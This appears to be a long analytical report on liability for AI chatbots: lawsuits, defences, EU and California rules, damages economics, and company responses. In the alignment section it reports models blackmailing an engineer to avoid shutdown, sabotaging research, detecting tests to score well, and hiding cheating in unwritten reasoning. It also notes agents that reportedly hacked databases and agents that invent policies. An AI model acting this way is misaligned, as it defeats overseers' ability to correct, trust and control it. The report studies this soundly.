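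There is also a legal reason to choose these targets. American courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. For example, they have refused to apply strict liability to the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court held that the Lyft app was a product when a pedestrian claimed its design had distracted the driver who hit him. The court did so because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

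In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this distinction to a chatbot. The judge ruled that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that although the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide may have done the harm, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

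A design claim can also help the plaintiff show that a fix existed. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports their allegation that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave more direct guidance and used what it remembered of Nelson's habits to shape later replies. If that is true, the parents could point to a safer design that OpenAI had already sold.

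The line between design and content is clearest for a missing age check, which involves no words. It is much less clear for flattery, because training a model to agree with people is a design choice, but users experience it only through the model's replies. A court that extended the Garcia reasoning far enough could treat almost any complaint about content as a complaint about design, since everything a model writes results from how its developer built it.

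### The defences

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, the victims couldn't claim strict liability, but they could still claim negligence.

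Companies also invoke free speech. Character Technologies, whose chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what its characters wrote, and compared those characters to the ones in video games. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage of the case that such words were speech.

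*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some merit, because people may want to read an opinion even if no person wrote it, and a rule that let people sue over any disturbing answer would make chatbots useless for discussing suicide, war or crime. But a free-speech defence is harder to apply to an age check.

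Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post. Social media companies have relied on it heavily, with mixed success. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge again rejected the defence in November 2025 and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial. An AI developer probably has a weaker claim to this protection, because its own model generates the text.

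Causation may be the hardest issue for victims. In one of the Florida State cases, OpenAI says that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that he is to blame for putting factual information to criminal use, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When someone dies by suicide, the company can point to other troubles in that person's life. Social media companies and teenage plaintiffs have already fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

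This defence works best when a design slightly raises the risk to many users. Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year even if they didn't use it, and a flaw in its design adds another 100 deaths. If each family must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, every claim could fail, because the chatbot caused only about 1 in 100 of the deaths. A family with a transcript in which the chatbot discouraged the user from seeking help has much better evidence.

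Finally, a company can blame the user for breaking its terms. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent and anyone from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But product liability law generally expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore an age limit that nobody checks.

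The defence is weaker still when the victim never agreed to any terms. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Adams had not agreed to any terms Soelberg accepted when he opened his account.

### Where the cases stand

Garcia's case went furthest before it ended. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI at 14, when app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He formed an attachment to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or had caused the death.

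The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Google had allegedly contributed technology to the chatbot and helped to integrate it. With enterprise APIs, a deployer's customer could use the same theory to sue the developer of the underlying model, regardless of the contract between the two companies, though that contract might still require the deployer to reimburse the developer. A passenger who lost only C$650 would face a bigger obstacle, because product liability is usually limited to physical harm.

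In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The families may have received a lot of money, but other developers cannot tell how much such a death is likely to cost them. Also, no appeals court reviewed the rulings on speech and products.

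| Proceeding | Who sued | Main steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four related cases | Families of young users | Motion to dismiss *Garcia* mostly failed in May 2025; settlement in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), including *Raine* | Users, families and estates | Coordination of 12 cases in February 2026; plaintiffs' lawyers expect newer cases to join |
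| Federal suit over the Soelberg deaths | Soelberg's estate | Judge refused to halt or dismiss it on April 13, 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Victims and relatives | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits |
| State suit against OpenAI | Florida | Filed in June 2026 |
| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Filed on October 14, 2026 |

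The San Francisco order of February 2026 put the 12 cases under one judge because they raise common questions about ChatGPT. It did not address whether ChatGPT was defective. OpenAI supported the coordination, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a judge took charge of them.

The federal ruling of April 13 did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, so it was less important than some headlines suggested. OpenAI had argued that the suit by Soelberg's estate was too similar to the one Adams's estate had filed in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, since a design that encouraged Soelberg's suicide might not be the design that caused his mother's death. He let both cases proceed at the same time.

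On the same day, another court granted immediate relief to a third party, a woman who alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May. The order protected only one person from one user, and it cost OpenAI almost nothing.

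The states rely mainly on a different kind of law. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight October suits accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. With Florida's suit, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same allegations. A state can also sue over harms too small for any victim to bring a case.

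Nonprofits have tried a similar approach to harm caused by AI agents. In November 2026, four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law, seeking a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other incidents, that agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack a university library.

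### How large the payments might be

No jury award against a chatbot company offers a guide, so the nearest comparison is social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user known as K.G.M. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and found Meta 70% responsible. Because the verdict was for negligence, it did not settle whether a platform is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California's courts should rule that a platform's features are products.

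Meta's share was $4.2 million, which the company takes in every 11 minutes at its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or about 16 hours of revenue, in a consumer protection case that the state had brought.

Thousands of similar suits are pending in California. If 2,000 of them ended like K.G.M.'s, Meta's share would be $8.4 billion, or about 4% of a year's revenue. Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix suggest may have encouraged the states to pursue OpenAI. A settlement would have to cost Meta $2 billion to equal 1% of its annual revenue.

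Comparing damages with a company's total revenue can be misleading. A company with $200 billion of revenue still has good reason to spend $1 million on a fix that saves $4 million in damages. Total revenue matters when the fix makes people use the product less. If removing an addictive feature reduced Meta's revenue by 1%, Meta would lose $2 billion a year, more than five times the New Mexico award.

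OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. If each of the 12 cases in the original San Francisco order ended in a $6 million award, OpenAI would pay $72 million, while a safety change costing 1% of its revenue would come to $130 million every year. Juries may award much more for a death than for K.G.M.'s injuries, but some of the 12 plaintiffs will probably lose.

### New rules in Europe and California

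The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it will not help people harmed by older ones. A substantial change can make an old product count as new, and courts will have to decide which model updates are substantial.

Under the directive, a person can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data. Someone diagnosed with depression caused by an AI companion could therefore have a claim, and so could a family whose AI agent deleted its photographs. A business that lost its customer database could not claim, because the directive protects only individuals. A traveller who lost money on a fare could not claim either. Developers cannot use contract terms to escape this liability.

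The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, its companion chatbot law has required operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Chatbots that businesses use only for customer service are exempt.

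Someone injured by a violation of the law can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This minimum helps when the harm would otherwise be too small to justify a lawsuit. For example, if a missing reminder did a teenager $50 of harm, they could claim $1,000. A second California law, also in force since January, bars developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

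### When only some victims are paid

A company that pays full compensation to one victim in ten pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, to deter the company properly, a court should set the total award at the loss divided by the chance that the company will have to pay. If that chance is one in ten, the award should be ten times the loss.

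Suppose an AI companion does $100 million of harm a year, and its developer could halve that harm with a fix that costs $5 million to make and $20 million in lost subscriptions. If the developer has to compensate one victim in ten for their losses, the fix saves it $5 million and costs it $25 million. If courts award those same victims ten times their losses, the fix saves $50 million, which leaves the developer $25 million ahead.

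A total award of ten times the compensation includes punitive damages of nine times the compensation, just within the Supreme Court's usual limit. If only one victim in 50 were paid, punitive damages would have to be 49 times the compensation for the company to bear the full cost of the harm. K.G.M.'s total award was twice her compensation, which would be the right multiple if half of all such victims recovered their losses. American juries also award punitive damages out of anger at what a company did, and seldom ask how many other victims went unpaid.

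A multiplier that is too high also does harm. The families of people who die after long conversations with a chatbot are much more likely to sue than people who waste an evening on it. If half of those families won and courts still awarded each one ten times its loss, the company would pay five times the harm it caused. It might then train its model to end the conversation whenever someone mentions sadness, which would leave many people worse off.

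European courts rarely award punitive damages, and the new directive provides only compensation. Its rules on evidence address the same problem by helping more victims win. If the rules raised companies' share of the cost of harm from one-tenth to three-tenths, the fix in the example would save the developer $15 million instead of $5 million, which is still less than the fix would cost.

### What happened when aircraft makers lost less

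Making the manufacturer pay can also make customers less careful. In 1994 Congress largely freed the makers of small aircraft from lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% when a plane reached that age, even though its maker then had less to lose. Pilots and owners seem to have taken more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

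The finding is a good reason not to assume that more liability always means fewer injuries. But the manufacturers had already been fully liable for these planes for 18 years, during which most design faults had probably come to light. OpenAI, by contrast, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. The study does not show what would have happened if the manufacturers had never been liable.

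It also depends on what the customer can do. Pilots are trained and can put off a night flight, replace a worn part or file a flight plan. Some AI users are in a similar position. A lawyer can check a citation, and a company can keep an agent away from its live database.

Sewell Setzer was not in that position, and the adults around him struggled too. According to his mother's complaint, his parents noticed that he was withdrawing, took him to a therapist and later confiscated his phone, but he found it. The therapist did not know he was using Character.AI and blamed social media. In the experiments on flattery, ordinary users often mistook it for fairness, and people losing touch with reality are even less able to judge whether a chatbot is misleading them. The case for limiting developers' liability is therefore much stronger for a coding agent than for a companion chatbot.

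### Whether liability discourages research

Companies have long worried that a study of their product's dangers will be shown to a jury, and *Garcia* gives them some reason to. In 2021, when Character.AI's founders still worked at Google and wanted to release a chatbot there, other Google employees allegedly warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's output. The judge held that, if the allegations were true, this research could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

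*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court could not consider, at that early stage, anything Google had done since to correct the problem. The judge also relied on an earlier case in which a bank's own investigator had found unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. That investigation helped show that the bank knew about the fraud. The same claim would have failed against a bank that had merely ignored red flags.

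That claim was for aiding and abetting someone else's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Ignorance is a weaker defense to most claims against a product's maker. Strict liability for a design defect doesn't depend on what the company knew, and a negligent company is liable for dangers it should have discovered. Sharkey thinks that liability, on balance, encourages research, and compares AI to prescription drugs. Clinical trials cannot reveal every danger, and the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for more once a drug is on sale.

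Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the company expects to fix what it finds. Suppose a developer that does no research expects to pay $10 million in damages. If it finds a problem and fixes it for $4 million, it expects to pay $2 million in damages, saving $4 million overall. But if the fix would cost $30 million in lost subscriptions, the developer may leave the problem in place. The research could then raise its expected damages to $25 million, leaving it worse off than if it had done none. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage research where the failure brings in revenue, as it can with AI companions.

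Plaintiffs already cite companies' internal warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes a press release alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings from inside the company that it was "dangerously sycophantic". A jury might well be angrier at a company that ignored its experts than at one that had none. OpenAI has nevertheless published some unflattering research, including its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

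The law protects companies that repair their products better than it protects companies that research their products' failures. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the original design was defective. California's courts do allow this in strict liability cases, and most of the families suing OpenAI have filed there. Under the European directive, a court can order a company to hand over the evidence it has, but a company that never studied the problem will have little evidence.

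## Judging what a company's response has fixed

After a lawsuit or scandal, a company usually announces a change, anything from a new warning to a retrained model. The table lists six kinds of response, roughly from the cheapest to the deepest, which change how the model tends to behave even in situations nobody has tested.

| Response | Example | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice that the chatbot can be wrong | People who see the notice act differently from people who don't |
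| Barring some users | An age limit | Fewer people in the barred group come to harm, on this product or any other |
| Removing a feature | Bing's turn caps | The failure stops and does not return through another feature |
| Filter around the model | A classifier that blocks dangerous commands | It catches most failures, blocks few harmless requests, and still works when people try to get around it |
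| Retraining on the reported case | Teaching the model to refuse a request that made the news | The model behaves well on new versions of the case with the filter off |
| Change that also improves untested behaviour | Teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour | The model does better on unrelated tests that the developer did not use to design the change |

A simple restriction on a product can protect its users better than a change to the underlying model. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a child. If the pharmacy makes the bot refuse all questions about doses, its customers are safe from this error the same afternoon. Retraining the model might take months and still leave one wrong dose in 10,000 answers. But the pharmacy's restriction doesn't protect customers of other pharmacies that use the same model.

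Warnings are the easiest response to overrate. In the experiments on sycophancy, telling people that an AI had written the advice did not make the advice less persuasive. A warning can also help the company more than the user, as OpenAI's did when Mark Walters sued the company over a false statement.

A filter may block one message while the conversation continues in the same direction. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a chat from a bankruptcy filing in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old on Character.AI. The app filtered a message during a sexual exchange, and the character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. A company that counted only blocked messages would record this as a success.

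### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. On the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots.

The larger change came a year later, on October 29, 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, with the limit shrinking over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. To work out who was under 18, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona. It also promised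 teenagers new ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters.

This response bars some users from a feature but doesn't change the characters, so an 18-year-old can still have the conversations that the company considers unsuitable for a 17-year-old. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also warns that young people could still come across unsuitable content on the app, partly because anyone can create a chatbot there.

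No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the ban reduced harm. The company's own figures could easily be misleading. Suppose it barred 100,000 teenagers, of whom 20,000 passed as adults, 50,000 moved to an equally risky app and 30,000 gave up companions. The company would record no harm to known minors, but the actual harm to these teenagers would have fallen by only 30%. Measuring the actual change would require following the teenagers after the ban.

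Garcia's lawsuit may not have caused both changes, even though they came on the same day or later. The company could hardly have built the 2024 restrictions in one day. It may have expected the suit and prepared for it, or brought forward an announcement it was planning anyway.

The 2025 ban has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. More families had sued, a judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May, and California's companion chatbot law was due to take effect about five weeks after the ban. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. A response that varies with the pressure is better evidence of a cause. X, for example, restricted Grok's images only in places where they were illegal.

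Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026. The order of events doesn't prove that the ban or the lawsuits ruined the company, which could also have failed because of its costs or competitors. The bankruptcy also makes the ban harder to evaluate. If the app loses users, the number of harmful chats will probably fall even if each chat is as risky as before, so an outsider should look for the rate of harm per user.

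Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for the app that would also give the buyer the records of users' conversations. A new owner might be able to remove the age limit with a small change to the software, although laws such as California's would restrict what the owner could then offer minors.

### OpenAI's changes for teenagers and people in distress

OpenAI made several changes after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025.

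| Change | Date | Time after the Raines' suit | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | September 2025 | 1 month | Removing features and warning parents |
| New handling of distress in GPT-5 | October 2025 | 2 months | Retraining |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | 5 months | Barring some users from some content |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | 12 months | A mixture |

Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. The controls can help only families that set them up, and an alert is useful only if it reaches the parent.

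Age prediction estimates whether someone is a minor based on how they use their account, so it can protect teenagers whose parents have done nothing. But its errors affect revenue. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors. A strict setting catches 90% of the minors but also restricts 5% of the adults, or 45,000 people, who may complain or leave. A looser setting restricts only 9,000 adults but catches just 70% of the minors, missing 30,000 instead of 10,000. The company can call either setting "age prediction", and if it worries about losing adults, it has a reason to choose the looser one. An outsider should therefore ask for both error rates.

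The new handling of distress was the most fundamental of these changes because it altered the model's replies to everyone, including adults and any teenagers who lie about their age. OpenAI reported safer replies in its own tests of long, difficult conversations.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) quotes a report that this version came with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual chats.

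About seven weeks later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published the results of its own tests. It called the product an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most of the safeguards did not work and that ChatGPT did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that the product still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting and acted like a friend who was always available.

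OpenAI's results and Common Sense Media's could both be right, because OpenAI tested the model's replies and Common Sense Media tested the product a family would use. ChatGPT could answer a suicidal teenager well and still not alert the parent. Brinsa describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately dangerous conversations. Four accounts are enough to show that alerts can fail, but the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

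The formula can explain only some of these failures. Encouraging teenagers to keep chatting may bring in revenue, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to leave that behaviour in place. But OpenAI earns nothing from a missing alert and could be sued over it, so a technical fault or a cautious alert threshold is a more likely explanation.

None of these tests measured whether fewer teenagers came to harm. OpenAI could have learned more by introducing the alerts in some regions a few months before others and comparing what happened to teenagers in each. But serious harm is rare, so the comparison would need a very large number of users.

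The timing again suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuit mattered. OpenAI released parental controls within weeks of the suit, but it may already have been working on them. It had also withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, so it did not always need a lawsuit to act.

### The disagreement about deeper problems

People disagree about whether retraining a model in response to customer complaints also helps with problems that customers can't see, such as the model behaving well only when it detects a test.

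Optimists argue that a product has to be reliable to sell. A bank won't let an agent move money if the agent ignores instructions, so developers have to learn how to make models do what people want, and the lessons should carry over to more powerful models. Some optimists add that the pressure doesn't have to come only from customers, because once the public takes the danger seriously, regulators, journalists and industry standards could make it nearly impossible to release a powerful model that fails expert tests.

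Sceptics reply that the market rewards systems that look right to users. Training that removes embarrassing answers helps sales, but it may not work on a model that can detect when it is being tested. Companies will fund research that helps sell their products, so the neglected problems will be the ones with no commercial payoff. Sceptics worry more that a company will solve the visible problems and conclude that its models are safe.

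Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned, meaning that they mostly behave as people intend, but that he remains very worried about future ones. An optimist and a sceptic could each cite part of this assessment, so the good behaviour of today's products does not settle the argument between them.

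Some evidence suggests that public pressure can make developers make real sacrifices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents with misbehaving models. But the public heard about those incidents, and the sceptics' argument concerns failures that nobody notices. For those, it matters more whether a fix for one failure also prevents others.

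### When Anthropic trained on its own test

Anthropic has studied this question in one of its own models. It had earlier found that AI models from several companies sometimes did something clearly wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the results with three invented scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

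| Training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

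The last two methods have equally good results in the table, though one needed 28 times as much material. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in a broader audit, even though its training material was much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour in the scenarios rose to 19%.

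The same difference appeared in Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Such scores are also hard to trust because a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research into the inner workings of models, this is why Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests.

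These experiments support the sceptics' view of narrow fixes. A customer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought Sonnet 4.5 was fixed. Anthropic found the remaining problems by running audits that few customers would have run or asked for. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on a test makes remaining problems harder to detect, so a narrow fix can leave a company knowing less about its model than before.

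The experiments also partly support the optimists' view, since a commercial company found a method that carried over and now uses it in its products. It is less clear that customers prompted the company to look for one.

The original failure occurred because most of Anthropic's earlier safety training used ordinary chats, which had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with but not for agents that use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even though the model had no use for the tools in those conversations. A developer that fixes a failure in its chatbot should therefore test the fix again in any agent built on the same model.

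The study tested a few scenarios, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Evidence from other fixes

Some targeted fixes work beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and measured the result. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

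If this works as well on commercial models, it could greatly reduce C, the cost of a fix, and make more repairs worth paying for. But the agents could improve their methods only because benchmarks for these failures already existed, so they could not have done the same for a failure nobody had thought to measure.

One developer's success with a fix is weak evidence that it will work for another, because identical retraining can affect different models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models that received exactly the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

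Anthropic's more recent experience has been less encouraging than the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, since one method can generalise well even if most do not. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As with GPT-6 Astra, this makes it harder to tell whether the model is cheating less or hiding it better.

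A model can also cause little harm because it is not yet very capable. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, a good safety record so far is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave after the same training.

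METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it themselves. She points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

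On the whole, the evidence favours the sceptics when a company has fixed only the case that customers reported. It gives the optimists more support when the company trained more broadly and then checked the result with tests it had not used in training. An outsider can ask which of these a company did without settling the larger dispute.

### What companies publish research on

Published research is another clue to which problems companies work on. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "clinician", "misinformation",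 "addictive" and "hallucinations". They split credit for a paper proportionally when its authors came from several institutions.

Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with these subjects. The universities' share was also low, at 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Such problems are hard for university researchers to study because they lack access to the companies' records of how people use their products.

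The breakdown by subject fits the commercial explanation better. These shares come from dividing the researchers' counts by each group's total output.

| Subject | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medical uses | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Influence on behaviour, including sycophancy and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |

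Companies gave twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to accuracy, which paying customers can often check, and about a third as large a share to misinformation, which often harms people other than the customer. But the numbers are small. The companies' 0.4% for influence on behaviour is six papers, and neither group published any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

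Published papers are also only part of companies' work. Companies may keep research private to protect a product or avoid a lawsuit, and engineers can fix a failure without writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their search would have missed a study of "emotional reliance" that never used the word "addictive". Their count ended a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more about how their products behave in use.

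## Changing the product or its terms so that a fix pays

An unprofitable fix can become profitable if one of the numbers in the formula changes. Customers, courts and legislators can raise the returned share, s. A company can stop the failure from earning money, which makes ΔR less negative. Anyone who builds a test or a repair method that several companies can use lowers the cost of the fix, C.

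### Paying only for results

Some sellers of customer-service agents charge for each problem the agent solves. This should raise the returned share, because the seller earns nothing when the agent fails.

Intercom, a software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, however many questions the customer asks. It charges nothing if the customer asks for a human. But Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help, even if they leave frustrated. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

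If Fin had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim the bereavement fare after his trip, he would have left the chat satisfied and Intercom would have earned $0.99. Intercom would have kept that money when he later argued with the airline by email, because he had not gone back to the chat. Even if he had gone back, Intercom would have lost only the $0.99, about 0.2% of what the mistake cost him.

Charging by result can also discourage honest answers. Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin makes up a refund rule and the customer believes it, but nothing if Fin replies that it has no answer and a human takes over. If a fix made Fin hand over 2,000 of these conversations a month instead of making up an answer, Intercom would lose $1,980 a month. A business that uses Fin can prevent this loss for questions it foresees by setting up a procedure that ends with a handoff, because Intercom also charges $0.99 for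 those handoffs.

Sierra, a competitor, also says it gets paid only when it completes a task. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), written after the company had sold this way for 18 months, concluded that the pricing works only where the software acts largely on its own and everyone can see that the software produced the result. The company thinks charging by usage suits APIs better, since nobody can tie a business result to one API call. Payment by result therefore puts pressure to fix failures on the company that sells the finished agent, while the developer of the underlying model may still earn the same for a wrong answer as for a right one.

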